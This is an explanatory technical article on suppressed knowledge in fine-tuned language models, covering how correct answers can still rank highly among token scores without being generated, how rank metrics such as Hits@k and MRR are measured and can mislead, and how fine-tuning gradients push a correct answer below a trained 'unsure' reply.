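# Suppressed knowledge in fine-tuned language models: correct answers ranked highly but not generated

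## What it means for a model to know an answer it does not give

Suppressed knowledge is information that a language model still contains but that further training has made it unlikely to output. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers usually train one on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on smaller sets of examples until it behaves like an assistant. Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model worse at questions it used to answer correctly. It may have destroyed the information behind the answer, or it may have left that information in place and made another output more likely than the correct answer.

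A user who reads only the replies cannot tell whether a model has lost an answer or still has it but does not give it. Information that is still in the model may come back with a better prompt or a little retraining, whereas a model that has lost a fact must learn it again. The difference also matters to a developer who wanted an answer removed, such as instructions for making a weapon, because an answer that is only suppressed is still in the model. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, point out that suppressing an unwanted behaviour does not guarantee that the internal representations supporting it are gone.

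### From question to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has about 128,000 of them. The model turns each token of a question into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every list in the light of the tokens before it. The lists inside the stack are the model's hidden states. After the last layer, an output layer uses the hidden state at the end of the question to give every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

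$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Softmax produces positive probabilities that add up to 1, and it keeps the tokens in the same order as their logits. The rank of the correct answer, meaning the position of its token when all tokens are sorted by score, is therefore the same for logits and probabilities.

A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding takes the token at rank 1. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it sometimes picks a lower-ranked one. Either way, the chosen token is added to the text, and the computation runs again for the next one.

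*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gap between scores and output with the capital of Washington state. A model may output "Seattle", the state's largest city, while still giving a high score to "Olympia", the correct answer. In an invented example, "Seattle" has a logit of 15 and "Olympia" a logit of 14, so softmax makes "Seattle" about 2.7 times as probable. Greedy decoding then outputs "Seattle" every time. If the two tokens share nearly all the probability, sampling outputs "Olympia" in roughly 27% of attempts. Raising the logit of "Olympia" by slightly more than one point would make the greedy answer correct, with hardly any change in the network.

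A model can also rank the correct answer highly when it declines to answer. Tao and colleagues told their models to reply "unsure" if they did not know, and showed them an example question about the capital of an invented country. On some real questions, Llama 3 8B replied "unsure" while the correct answer, or part of it, ranked second. Tao and colleagues interpret such cases as a gap between what a model stores and what it expresses. That interpretation is reasonable, but a high rank does not establish that the model has stored the answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of Washington might rank Olympia highly because it has learned which names go with the state, without having learned that Olympia is the capital.

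### The stages of training

During pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to later training, treats this skill as the source of everything the model knows. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions, because such lists are common in its training text.

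Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on pairs of prompts and example responses. It uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains in describing how one family of open models was developed. The training text is different, so the model learns to produce responses of a certain form, including refusals or admissions of ignorance if the examples contain them.

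Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It is a simpler alternative to an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, making those that earn a high reward more likely. With human feedback, people compare responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to score highly on that reward model, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to a reference model, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A newer version replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution.

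Alignment fine-tuning is training after pretraining that makes a model follow instructions, decline some requests and match human preferences. Most of it concerns how the model responds, but it changes the weights, the adjustable numbers that also store the model's facts, so it can damage facts that no training example mentions.

### Forgetting, suppression and never having known

Forgetting means that the model no longer contains the information needed for the correct answer, while suppression means that the information is still there but training has made the model unlikely to give that answer. Both terms describe a change, and both can be partial. Fine-tuning can weaken a fact and also lower the correct answer's rank.

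A model stores facts in its weights, and its hidden states carry a fact only when a prompt elicits it. A fact may therefore be in the weights but absent from the hidden states that a particular question produces. This makes failing to find an answer in those hidden states weaker evidence of forgetting than it first appears.

A wrong answer can result from either forgetting or suppression, and the output alone doesn't show which, because decoding reduces many thousands of logits to a single token. For example, a model asked for the capital of Washington might answer "Olympia" before fine-tuning and "Seattle" afterward. Fine-tuning may have erased the link between the state and its capital, so the model defaults to the best-known city. Or it may have left the link intact and raised the logit for "Seattle" slightly above the one for "Olympia".

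A refusal does not show whether a model knows the answer. Training on examples that begin "I can't help with that" makes a refusal the most likely opening, whether or not the model could have given the answer. A model that had lost the fact and learned to decline unfamiliar questions would produce the same refusal.

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari et al., 2022) describes an extreme case in image classifiers. If training on a new task only reorders the features that a network passes to the output layer for an old task, that layer applies its weights to the wrong features, and performance on the old task collapses. The features still contain the same information, so a new output layer would restore the old accuracy.

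A third possibility is that the base model never knew the answer. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) accounts for this by sorting questions before fine-tuning, using a method that Gekhman and colleagues introduced in 2024. The method puts each question to the model several times, with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact counts as highly known if the model answers correctly under every set of examples and as unknown if it never does, with two grades in between. A fact can be forgotten or suppressed only if the model knew it beforehand. However, the sorting relies on outputs, so "unknown" also includes facts that the base model holds but does not express under those prompts.

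Any claim about what fine-tuning did to an answer therefore needs the same measurement before and after fine-tuning. The Washington example lacks this comparison because Tao and colleagues tested existing models, so the high score of "Olympia" does not show that fine-tuning pushed the answer down. A base model may also rank "Seattle" first because text about Washington mentions Seattle so often.

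Even a before-and-after comparison needs a baseline, which is the score a model would get with no knowledge of the matter. In a replication reported in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025), a network learned a series of image classification tasks, and a simple classifier used the network's internal features to classify images from the fifth task. As the network learned later tasks, the classifier's accuracy soon fell to where it had been before the network trained on the fifth task. It still classified a substantial share of the images correctly, because features learned on other tasks were enough to do so. Someone who looked only at the remaining accuracy would have mistaken it for retained knowledge. For language models, a reference model never trained on the facts in question can provide the baseline.

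### What each possibility predicts

Four kinds of test can help show whether a model knows an answer it does not give. Researchers can check the rank of the correct answer, or count how often it falls among the k highest-ranked tokens, a measure called Hits@k. They can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the answer from the model's hidden states. They can try elicitation, which means using prompting, reasoning, changes in decoding or light training to get the model to show what it knows. They can also retrain the model on the fact and measure how quickly it relearns it. In the table, "floor" means the score of a never-trained reference model.

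| Test | Forgetting | Suppression | Never known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the correct answer | Above the floor in the base model, at the floor after fine-tuning | Above the floor in the base model; after fine-tuning still above it, or conspicuously below it | At the floor before and after |
| Linear probe on hidden states | Beats the floor in the base model only | Beats the floor in both models | Beats the floor in neither |
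| Elicitation | Brings out the answer in the base model only | Brings out the answer in both, perhaps with more effort after fine-tuning | Brings out the answer in neither |
| Speed of relearning | Same as for a comparable new fact | Faster than for a comparable new fact | Same as for a comparable new fact |

Tests on the fine-tuned model alone cannot separate forgetting from never having known. Their predictions differ only in the base model.

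The entry "conspicuously below" is there because training that pushes specifically against an answer can drive it to the bottom of the ranking, rather than just below the output. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), on removing knowledge from a model that handles images and text, checks for this by ranking the four options of a multiple-choice question by the model's scores. A model without the knowledge should place the correct option in each of the four positions about equally often. If the correct option keeps coming last, anyone can recover it by choosing the option the model rates least likely, so the information must still be in the model.

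These are predictions for clean cases, and the tests can mislead. A failed elicitation may mean only that nobody tried the right prompt. A successful probe can overstate what the model knows. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) repeats a warning from van de Ven and colleagues that probe accuracy alone does not show that meaningful knowledge of a task remains. Fast relearning is evidence of retained knowledge only if the model relearns the old facts faster than it learns new facts of equal difficulty.

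### Where the distinction came from

The problem is older than language models. French (1999), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, traces it to papers by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 sums that involve adding one, then taught it the sums that involve adding two. Within five trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones had fallen from 100% to 20%, and after 15 it was zero. People who learn one list and then another forget far more gradually, which is why the network's abrupt loss is called catastrophic forgetting. French attributes it to the network's use of a single set of shared weights, because weights that suit the new material can be entirely wrong for the old.

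Those studies counted a fact as forgotten when the network's output strayed too far from the target. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, doubted that this was enough and used a measure from the nineteenth-century memory psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who had tested how much faster people relearn material they seem to have lost. If the network had completely unlearned its "ones" sums, they reasoned, it should relearn them no faster than sums it had never seen. They repeated the original experiment and then trained the network on the "ones" together with new sums involving three. Over the first 25 passes through the material, it made significantly fewer errors on the "ones" than on the new sums. A control network that learned both sets from scratch showed no such difference, so the advantage came from what the first network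 had kept. Over the first five passes, though, the first network's performance on the two sets was similar.

French adds that later work found forgetting that was not shallow in this way, and the disagreement has continued. Davari and colleagues compared probes trained just after a network had learned an image task with probes trained after it had learned others. The probes often lost little accuracy, even where the network's own answers had become much worse. Hess and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, found that networks lose newly learned information just as catastrophically from their internal representations as from their outputs, unless other tasks also teach it. Part of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline, because the loss can look small if the baseline does not exclude accuracy that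 a probe could reach without the network having learned the old task.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction to instruction-tuned language models in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, calling the two cases "pseudo forgetting" and "actual forgetting". They briefly trained fine-tuned models on text resembling the original pretraining data, then compared them with the base models. When performance returned to the base model's level, they concluded that fine-tuning had changed the kind of text the model tended to produce but not its knowledge. They took any remaining gap as evidence of lost knowledge. The same models showed pseudo forgetting early in fine-tuning and actual forgetting later.

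## Measuring where the correct answer ranks

A rank study finds where the correct answer ranks in a model's full list of token scores, instead of checking only whether the model outputs it. If a model stops giving an answer after fine-tuning, the rank shows whether that answer dropped to second place or below thousands of other tokens. The result depends heavily on the prompt, what counts as a match and how often matches occur by chance.

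### From logits to a rank

Researchers start with a prompt that ends where the answer should begin, such as "Question: What is the capital of Washington state? Answer:". They run the model on this text once and read the logits for the next token, without letting it write a reply. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $a$ is the correct token, the rank is

$$\text{rank}(a) = 1 + \left|\{v : z_v > z_a\}\right|$$

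The correct token's rank is one more than the number of tokens with a higher logit. Cavicchini, Giunchiglia and Staiano (2026) use the same definition in *KoRe*, which tests a way of supplying language models with facts from a database. To study fine-tuning, researchers then run the fine-tuned model on the same text and look up that token's rank again.

Researchers need to compare a model's answers before and after fine-tuning question by question, because average accuracy shows only the difference between gains and losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore reports the two separately. It covers four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, before and after instruction tuning. On knowledge questions, forgetting ranged from 6.8% to 23.4%, while gains on questions the models had previously got wrong ranged from 5.1% to 13.3%.

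Researchers can also repeat the lookup during training. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) did this with facts that an editing method had overwritten, so that a model answered "Apple" when the correct answer was "Microsoft". The edited answer started with a probability of 99.2% but dropped out of the top three after one and a half passes through the fine-tuning data. Facts from pretraining survived better despite starting at only about 60%, so a high initial probability does not guarantee that an answer will last.

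### Hits@k, reciprocal rank and the logit gap

Researchers usually condense the ranks from many questions into one number. Besides Hits@k, the share of correct answers in the top k, they use mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages one divided by the rank. Over $N$ questions with ranks $r_1, \dots, r_N$:

$$\text{Hits@}k = \frac{|\{i : r_i \le k\}|}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

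In an invented example, four correct answers rank 1, 1, 1 and 3 before fine-tuning and 1, 2, 4 and 9,000 afterward. Hits@1 falls from 75% to 25%, Hits@5 from 100% to 75%, and MRR from 0.83 to 0.44. If the last answer had fallen only to rank 90, Hits@1 and Hits@5 would be the same, and MRR would differ by less than 0.003. A fall to rank 90 may have quite a different explanation from a fall to rank 9,000, so a study of suppression should report the distribution of ranks as well as summary metrics.

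Ranks also don't show how far the correct token is behind the top-ranked one. The logit gap measures this as the top token's logit minus the correct token's logit, $g = z_{\text{top}} - z_a$, and softmax makes the top token $e^g$ times as probable. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) shows how large the gap can be even between high-ranked tokens. For the first word that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes when it solves a school mathematics problem, the top-ranked word had an average probability of 0.653 and the 20th-ranked word about 0.000013. That is a ratio of about 50,000, or a logit gap of roughly 11. A model would almost never produce the 20th-ranked word, even though rank 20 is near the top of a vocabulary with more than 100,000 tokens. By contrast, a model that is undecided among hundreds of surnames might put the correct one at rank 200 with a small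 gap.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random sampling is, changes the probabilities but not the ranks. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, because it divides all the logits by the same positive number. In the earlier example, where "Seattle" leads "Olympia" by one point, "Olympia" ranks second at every temperature, but its chance of being sampled is 12% at a temperature of 0.5, 27% at 1 and 38% at 2. A token with a much lower logit than the leader may rarely be sampled even at a high temperature. Kim and No calculate that a temperature of 2 raises the probability of their 20th-ranked word to about 0.0018, so eight samples would include it only 1.4% of the time.

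### Answers of several tokens

Most names take more than one token. Barmettler, Bernstein and Rossetto (2025), in *ConceptFormer*, rank each token at its own position in the correct answer and keep the worst result:

$$r = \max\{r_1, r_2, \dots, r_T\}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. If the three tokens of "New York Times" rank 3, 1 and 8, the whole answer has rank 8, so it counts toward Hits@10 but not Hits@5. Cavicchini and colleagues use the same rule but leave out articles and prepositions, which are weak evidence of whether a model knows the fact.

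The worst rank is better than an average because the later tokens of a name are often easy to predict. After "New York", a model may rank "Times" highly regardless of which newspaper the question is about. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compares a model's predictions before and after training it to forget facts about the novelist Stephen King. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence was 0.770 where the text was about to state one of the facts and 0.246 elsewhere. Most of the change came at the first token of each fact, and later tokens were largely unaffected, so averaging over all the tokens would have made the change look smaller.

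Under the worst-rank rule, an answer can count as a hit even though the model would hardly ever write it. If each of three tokens ranks fifth with a probability of 2%, the model produces the full answer about eight times in a million. Longer answers also have more tokens that could rank too low, so a dataset of long names will tend to have lower scores than a dataset of short ones.

The text around the answer can greatly affect its rank. Barmettler and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on sentences cut off just before a name. Its Hits@10 was 73.0% on sentences from Wikipedia but 24.5% on newly written sentences about similar facts. They attribute the difference to wording that the model had memorised during pretraining. Neither score measures how much factual knowledge the model has, and finding out what fine-tuning changed requires comparing the model before and after fine-tuning on identical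 prompts.

### Spelling and opening words

A correct answer may have several acceptable forms. "Red" and "red" are different tokens, and each may have another version that begins with a space. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the probabilities of these four forms. The natural equivalent for ranks is to use the best-ranked acceptable form. When a question has several correct answers, Cavicchini and colleagues accept any of them. But each extra form gives the model another chance to match by accident, so a study must use the same list of acceptable forms for every model it compares.

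Chat models create a more serious problem, because they often open with "The" or "I" instead of the answer. After "Answer:", a base model may rank "Olympia" first, while its chat version writes "The capital of Washington is Olympia." The chat model's answer is correct, but "Olympia" ranks lower at the first position. Someone who looked only at that position would mistake a change of phrasing for suppression.

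In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often chat models' first-token scores disagree with their written replies. They compared the highest-scoring answer letter with the choice in the reply on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions. Its accuracy was 41.0% judged by the replies and 34.9% judged by the first token. For a version of Mistral 7B, the two disagreed on only 10.2% of questions, and the accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other.

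Stricter instructions did not remove the problem. In a test on opinion surveys, Wang and colleagues showed the models a sample question that ended with "Answer: C". Llama 2 70B Chat's first-token scores favored C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly. First-token scores can also overstate a model's performance. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so all its written replies failed, but its first-token scores still favored an option each time. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were more stable than first-token answers when the wording of the question changed, and strongly cautions against relying on the first token alone.

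The pattern persists in newer chat models. Kim and No compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma4-31B, released in 2026. The base model spread its probability over several opening words, whereas the instruction-tuned model put nearly all of it on one. They also found that the opening word had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ability to solve problems. The model solved 85.41% of them when forced to start with its 20th-ranked word, compared with 87.69% when it started with its top-ranked word.

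A practical remedy is to add the same opening, such as "The capital of Washington is", to both models' prompts and rank the next token, where the answer now belongs. Even then, a model may prefer to continue with "the city of" or "located in". The added words can also help the model recall the answer, or make the two models look more alike. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports that disagreement between base and instruction-tuned models falls as the preceding text grows longer. A difference between models is therefore more convincing if it appears with several openings than if it appears with only one.

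### Do high ranks show hidden knowledge?

Tao and colleagues used Hits@k to argue that language models know far more than they output. They tested nine open models on questions from DBpedia (general facts from Wikipedia), IMDB (films) and GoodReads (books). They divided each dataset by how common its entities are, with the most common 10% in the top group.

The main reported result is for Llama 3 8B on DBpedia, where Hits@1 was 17.2% and Hits@5 was 57.9%. On common entities, Hits@100 reached 90.5%. The top 100 tokens make up less than 0.1% of the model's vocabulary, so this result seems to show that the model stores nearly all of these answers.

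The 57.9% figure is probably a mistake. The same paper's detailed results give Llama 3 8B a Hits@5 of 48.3% on common entities and less on rarer ones, so no average of them could reach 57.9%. The larger Llama 3 70B scored 57.8% in those results. A Hits@5 of 48.3% would still be far above Llama 3 8B's accuracy, but what counted as a hit is a more serious concern.

Tao and colleagues counted a match if any of the top k tokens shared three consecutive characters with the correct answer. They wanted to give credit for fragments, since models split many names into pieces. But this rule also matches "piano" and "champion" to "Olympia", and "her", "top" and "history" to "Christopher". Checking more tokens makes such matches more likely. If each unrelated token independently had a 2% chance of matching, the chance of at least one match would be about 10% for 5 tokens and about 87% for 100.

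On these assumptions, accidental matches alone could produce a Hits@100 close to 90%. They could less easily produce a Hits@5 of 48.3%, which would require each token to have about a 12% chance of matching by accident. That rate is possible, because the highest-ranked tokens tend to fit the question and may share common name fragments with the answer. The paper does not estimate the actual rate.

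The scores for individual models add to the doubt. The table shows Tao and colleagues' results for common entities in DBpedia, in percent. "Accuracy" is the percentage of the model's greedy-decoded answers that were correct.

| Model | Accuracy | Hits@5 | Hits@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1.2 | 23.3 | 75.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.0 | 25.9 | 70.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5 | 32.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.8 | 48.3 | 90.5 |
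| Llama 3 70B | 11.2 | 57.8 | 92.1 |

Qwen2 1.5B has a higher Hits@100 than Mistral 7B, although it answers 1.2% of the questions correctly and Mistral answers 16.5%. Vocabulary size may explain part of this. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, while Llama 3 has about 128,000 and Qwen2 about 150,000. A small vocabulary breaks names into shorter pieces, and a piece with fewer than three characters can never count as a match. Tao and colleagues instead attribute the higher scores of newer models to better training data.

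Llama 3 8B's accuracy was almost half as high on rare entities as on common ones (5.1% against 9.8%), but its Hits@100 was only slightly lower (87.1% against 90.5%). Tao and colleagues conclude that the model retains knowledge about rare entities but often fails to express it. Accidental matches would produce the same pattern, because they do not depend on how well the model knows an entity. On common books, Llama 3 70B had a lower Hits@100 than the smaller Llama 3 8B (44.2% against 67.8%), which is hard to explain if Hits@100 measures stored knowledge.

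Tao and colleagues defend the measure by pointing out that the gap between Hits@k and accuracy appears in every dataset, and that Hits@k ranks the models differently from accuracy, but neither fact rules out chance. Stricter scoring produces much lower numbers, at least in a different setting. Cavicchini and colleagues, who require every token of the answer to match exactly, report a Hits@10 of 22.3% for Qwen3-8B on the same kind of newly written sentences on which Llama 2 7B scored low.

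### What remains when "unsure" is not an option

Tao and colleagues also ran a more demanding test. When a model replied "unsure", they removed that word and other uninformative tokens, such as stop words and very short fragments, from its list of candidates. They then added the highest-ranked remaining token to the prompt and let the model complete the answer. The completed answer had to be correct, so a chance match of three letters was no longer enough.

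On common DBpedia entities, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 9.8% to 13.6% and that of Llama 3 70B from 11.2% to 23.0%. Mistral 7B's accuracy barely changed, from 16.5% to 16.7%. The Llama 3 70B result is the study's best evidence that a model can rank a correct answer highly but not generate it, because the model's accuracy doubled without retraining.

Llama 3 8B's gain of 3.8 percentage points is small compared with its Hits@100 of 90.5%. More than half of its replies on DBpedia were uninformative, so the filter turned at most about 8% of those into correct answers. Some of these may have been guesses, since a model that has to name a city will sometimes name the right one. But the filter tries only the best remaining candidate, so it misses correct answers further down the list. It gives a rough estimate of how many answers are easy to recover, and the true number of known answers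 could be higher or lower.

Tao and colleagues did not compare results from before and after fine-tuning, so these findings don't show that fine-tuning suppressed the answers. The instruction in their prompt alone may have caused "unsure" to rank above the correct answer.

### Comparing base and aligned models

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared models before and after alignment, but they ranked the tokens the aligned model chose rather than the correct answer. The aligned model first wrote a reply by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the reply so far, then checked where it ranked the aligned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if this "base rank" was 1, marginal if it was 2 or 3, and shifted if it was greater than 3.

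Using 1,000 examples, Lin and colleagues found that 77.7% of the tokens from Llama 2 7B Chat were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. Across three pairs of base and aligned models, only 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted, meaning that the base model did not rank them highly. Many of these expressed style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry", and the differences were largest near the start of the reply. Words that carried factual content were mostly the base model's first choice too. The researchers conclude that aligned models get the knowledge in their answers mainly from pretraining.

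That conclusion fits the evidence, but it concerns only knowledge that the aligned model expresses. This method cannot find a suppressed answer, because that answer never appears in the reply. Suppose a chat model writes "Seattle" where the base model ranked "Olympia" first and "Seattle" second. The method would check only the base model's rank for "Seattle" and record a marginal position, even though the answer had changed from right to wrong.

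Averages over whole replies can hide such changes, because a single word in a 100-word reply may decide whether it is correct. *Nudging* (2024) compared the aligned and base versions of larger models, including Llama 2 70B and Gemma 2 27B, and found that their predictions differ more often where the base model is uncertain. The base model is probably uncertain about facts it has only partly learned, and these may be the easiest to lose.

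Newer comparisons show that the size of the shift depends on the type of training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics questions in different ways. SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions moved token ranks substantially at many positions, while reinforcement learning moved them much less. SFT also lowered scores on four benchmarks that do not require much reasoning. The base model averaged 45.7% on these, two SFT versions 21.1% and 29.0%, and the reinforcement-learning version 53.2%.

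*The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method to models trained on reasoning. SFT left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%, close to the figures from 2023, and a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO again changed much less. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared two reinforcement-learning recipes on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. One trained model's predictions were almost identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions, and the other's at more than 98%. Where a trained model clearly differed from the base model, its first choice was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for one recipe and over 90% for the other.

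A model's answers can still change when most of its tokens stay the same. The Qwen Pilot Team had one of the trained models solve problems from a difficult mathematics competition, but swapped in the base model's choice at some positions where the two disagreed. Replacing about 5% of the tokens, or 29 per solution on average, reduced accuracy from about 25% to 8%, the base model's own level. The experiment tested mathematical reasoning, which differs from recalling a fact.

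To find suppressed answers, researchers must look up the correct token's rank in both models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) does this for confident errors and finds the correct token below rank 50 in more than 35% of cases, so the correct answer does not always rank just below the wrong one.

### Controls for a rank study

A rank study can support a claim about suppression if it deals with the problems above and with several others that arise in comparing two models:

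- Select the questions with one prompt and measure the ranks with another. Some of the answers that a base model ranks first will be lucky hits for that particular wording. Almost any change to the model would lower them, so using the same prompt for both steps exaggerates the damage from fine-tuning.
- Give both models identical text, once as plain text and once in the format of a chat. A base model may do badly with chat markers it has rarely seen, and a chat model may do badly without them. A drop that appears in only one format may come from the format.
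- Require exact tokens from a list of acceptable answers that the researchers fix in advance. For longer answers, check every token, and report the probability of the whole answer as well as its worst rank.
- Estimate how well the answer would rank without the fact. One way is to look up "Olympia" after questions about the capitals of other states. If it ranks 30th there too, rank 30 for Washington only shows that the model expects the name of a capital. A stricter baseline is a reference model that has had ordinary training but has never seen the fact in question.
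- Compare logit gaps or log-probabilities, never raw logits, between models. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a lower logit for "Olympia" after fine-tuning may mean nothing. The log-probabilities of both "Olympia" and "Seattle" show whether the correct answer fell, the wrong one rose, or both.
- Test whether the model can use the answer it ranks highly. Researchers can remove the winning token, as Tao and colleagues did, and count the wrong answers that result as well as the right ones. They should do the same with the base model, because an answer that was equally hard to bring out before fine-tuning was not suppressed by it.

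## How training lowers a correct answer without removing it

When developers train a model to reply "unsure" to a question, each training step raises the logit of "unsure" and lowers the logits of the other tokens. The correct answer can therefore lose first place but still rank above every wrong answer it outranked before. Training that penalises the correct answer directly can instead push it to the bottom of the ranking. This difference appears in a simplified four-token model derived from the training equations, and is not a published finding about real language models.

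### The gradient on the logits

SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target token $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives the probability minus the target:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ changes $z_i$ to $z_i - \eta(p_i - y_i)$. The target's logit rises by $\eta(1 - p_y)$, and every other logit falls by $\eta p_i$, so the logits of the most probable non-target tokens fall the most.

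Suppose a model gives "Olympia", "Seattle", "unsure" and "Tacoma" logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0 when someone asks for the capital of Washington. The example assumes that these are the only tokens, that training involves only this question, and that each logit can move freely. One step of size 2 toward "unsure" has this effect:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
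|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | 3 | 64.4% | 1.71 | 19.8% |
| Seattle | 2 | 23.7% | 1.53 | 16.5% |
| unsure | 1 | 8.7% | 2.83 | 60.4% |
| Tacoma | 0 | 3.2% | -0.06 | 3.4% |

Greedy decoding now outputs "unsure", and "Olympia" has dropped to rank 2. It still ranks above "Seattle", so a decoder that skipped "unsure" would output the correct answer. Tao and colleagues relied on this when they filtered "unsure" out of their models' candidates.

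### Why the other tokens keep their order

Take two tokens that are not the target, with $z_i$ above $z_j$ by a gap of $d$. After one step, the gap is

$$d' = d - \eta(p_i - p_j)$$

The gap between the two answers shrinks by an amount proportional to the difference between their probabilities. In the example, the gap between "Olympia" and "Seattle" falls from 1 to about 0.19. The order would reverse only if the step were larger than $d/(p_i - p_j)$, or about 2.46. A step of 3 would leave "Seattle" at 1.29 and "Olympia" at 1.07.

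A more general bound follows from the softmax formula:

$$p_i - p_j = (p_i + p_j)\tanh\left(\frac{d}{2}\right) < \frac{d}{2}$$

Any step of size 2 or less therefore preserves the order of the non-target tokens, whatever their logits. Repeated small steps bring those logits closer together without changing their order. Each step lowers the logit of "Olympia" by $\eta$ times the token's probability, so the decreases shrink as that probability falls.

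Under these assumptions, only a token that appears as a target can overtake the correct answer. If every training example begins with "unsure", "Sorry" or "I", an answer that started at rank 1 can fall no lower than rank 4. *The Alignment Paradox* found many correct tokens below rank 50, and this mechanism alone could not have moved them that far from rank 1.

A different loss can change how far the correct answer falls. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) examines GEM, a loss designed to limit how much probability SFT moves from other tokens to the target, and proves that it is equivalent to cross-entropy computed at a lower temperature. Lowering the temperature raises the leading token's computed probability, so training stops pushing sooner. At the logits reached after one step in the example, ordinary cross-entropy would still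 push "unsure" upward with a strength of 0.40, compared with 0.16 for GEM at a temperature of 0.5.

### When questions and tokens share parameters

A real model cannot adjust one question's logits in isolation, because it uses the same weights for every question. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, track how a training step on one prompt affects another. In terms of logits, their result says that training on prompt $x$ changes the logits for prompt $x'$ by approximately

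$$\Delta z(x') \approx -\eta\, K(x', x)\,\bigl(p(x) - y\bigr)$$

The matrix $K$, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a weight change that moves the logits for $x$ also moves the logits for $x'$. The four-token example assumes that $K$ is the identity matrix for the training question and zero for every other question.

This sharing can reverse the order of answers to questions outside the training set. The change to $x'$ depends on the probabilities for $x$, so the safeguard that kept "Olympia" above "Seattle" no longer applies. For example, on a second question about Washington, "Olympia" might have a logit of 2.2 and "Seattle" a logit of 2.0. If half of the change from the earlier training step carries over, "Olympia" loses 0.64 and "Seattle" only 0.24. "Seattle" then leads by 1.76 to 1.56, although nobody trained the model on that question.

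Tokens also share parameters within a single question. The output layer stores a list of numbers for each token, its unembedding vector $W_i$, and computes the token's logit as the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. If training changes the hidden state $h$, it changes the logit of token $i$ by

$$\Delta z_i \approx \eta \left\langle W_i,\; W_y - \sum_j p_j W_j \right\rangle$$

Training that raises a target token can also raise tokens with similar vectors. For example, training toward "unsure" might lift "unknown" above "Olympia", even though "unknown" never appeared in a training example.

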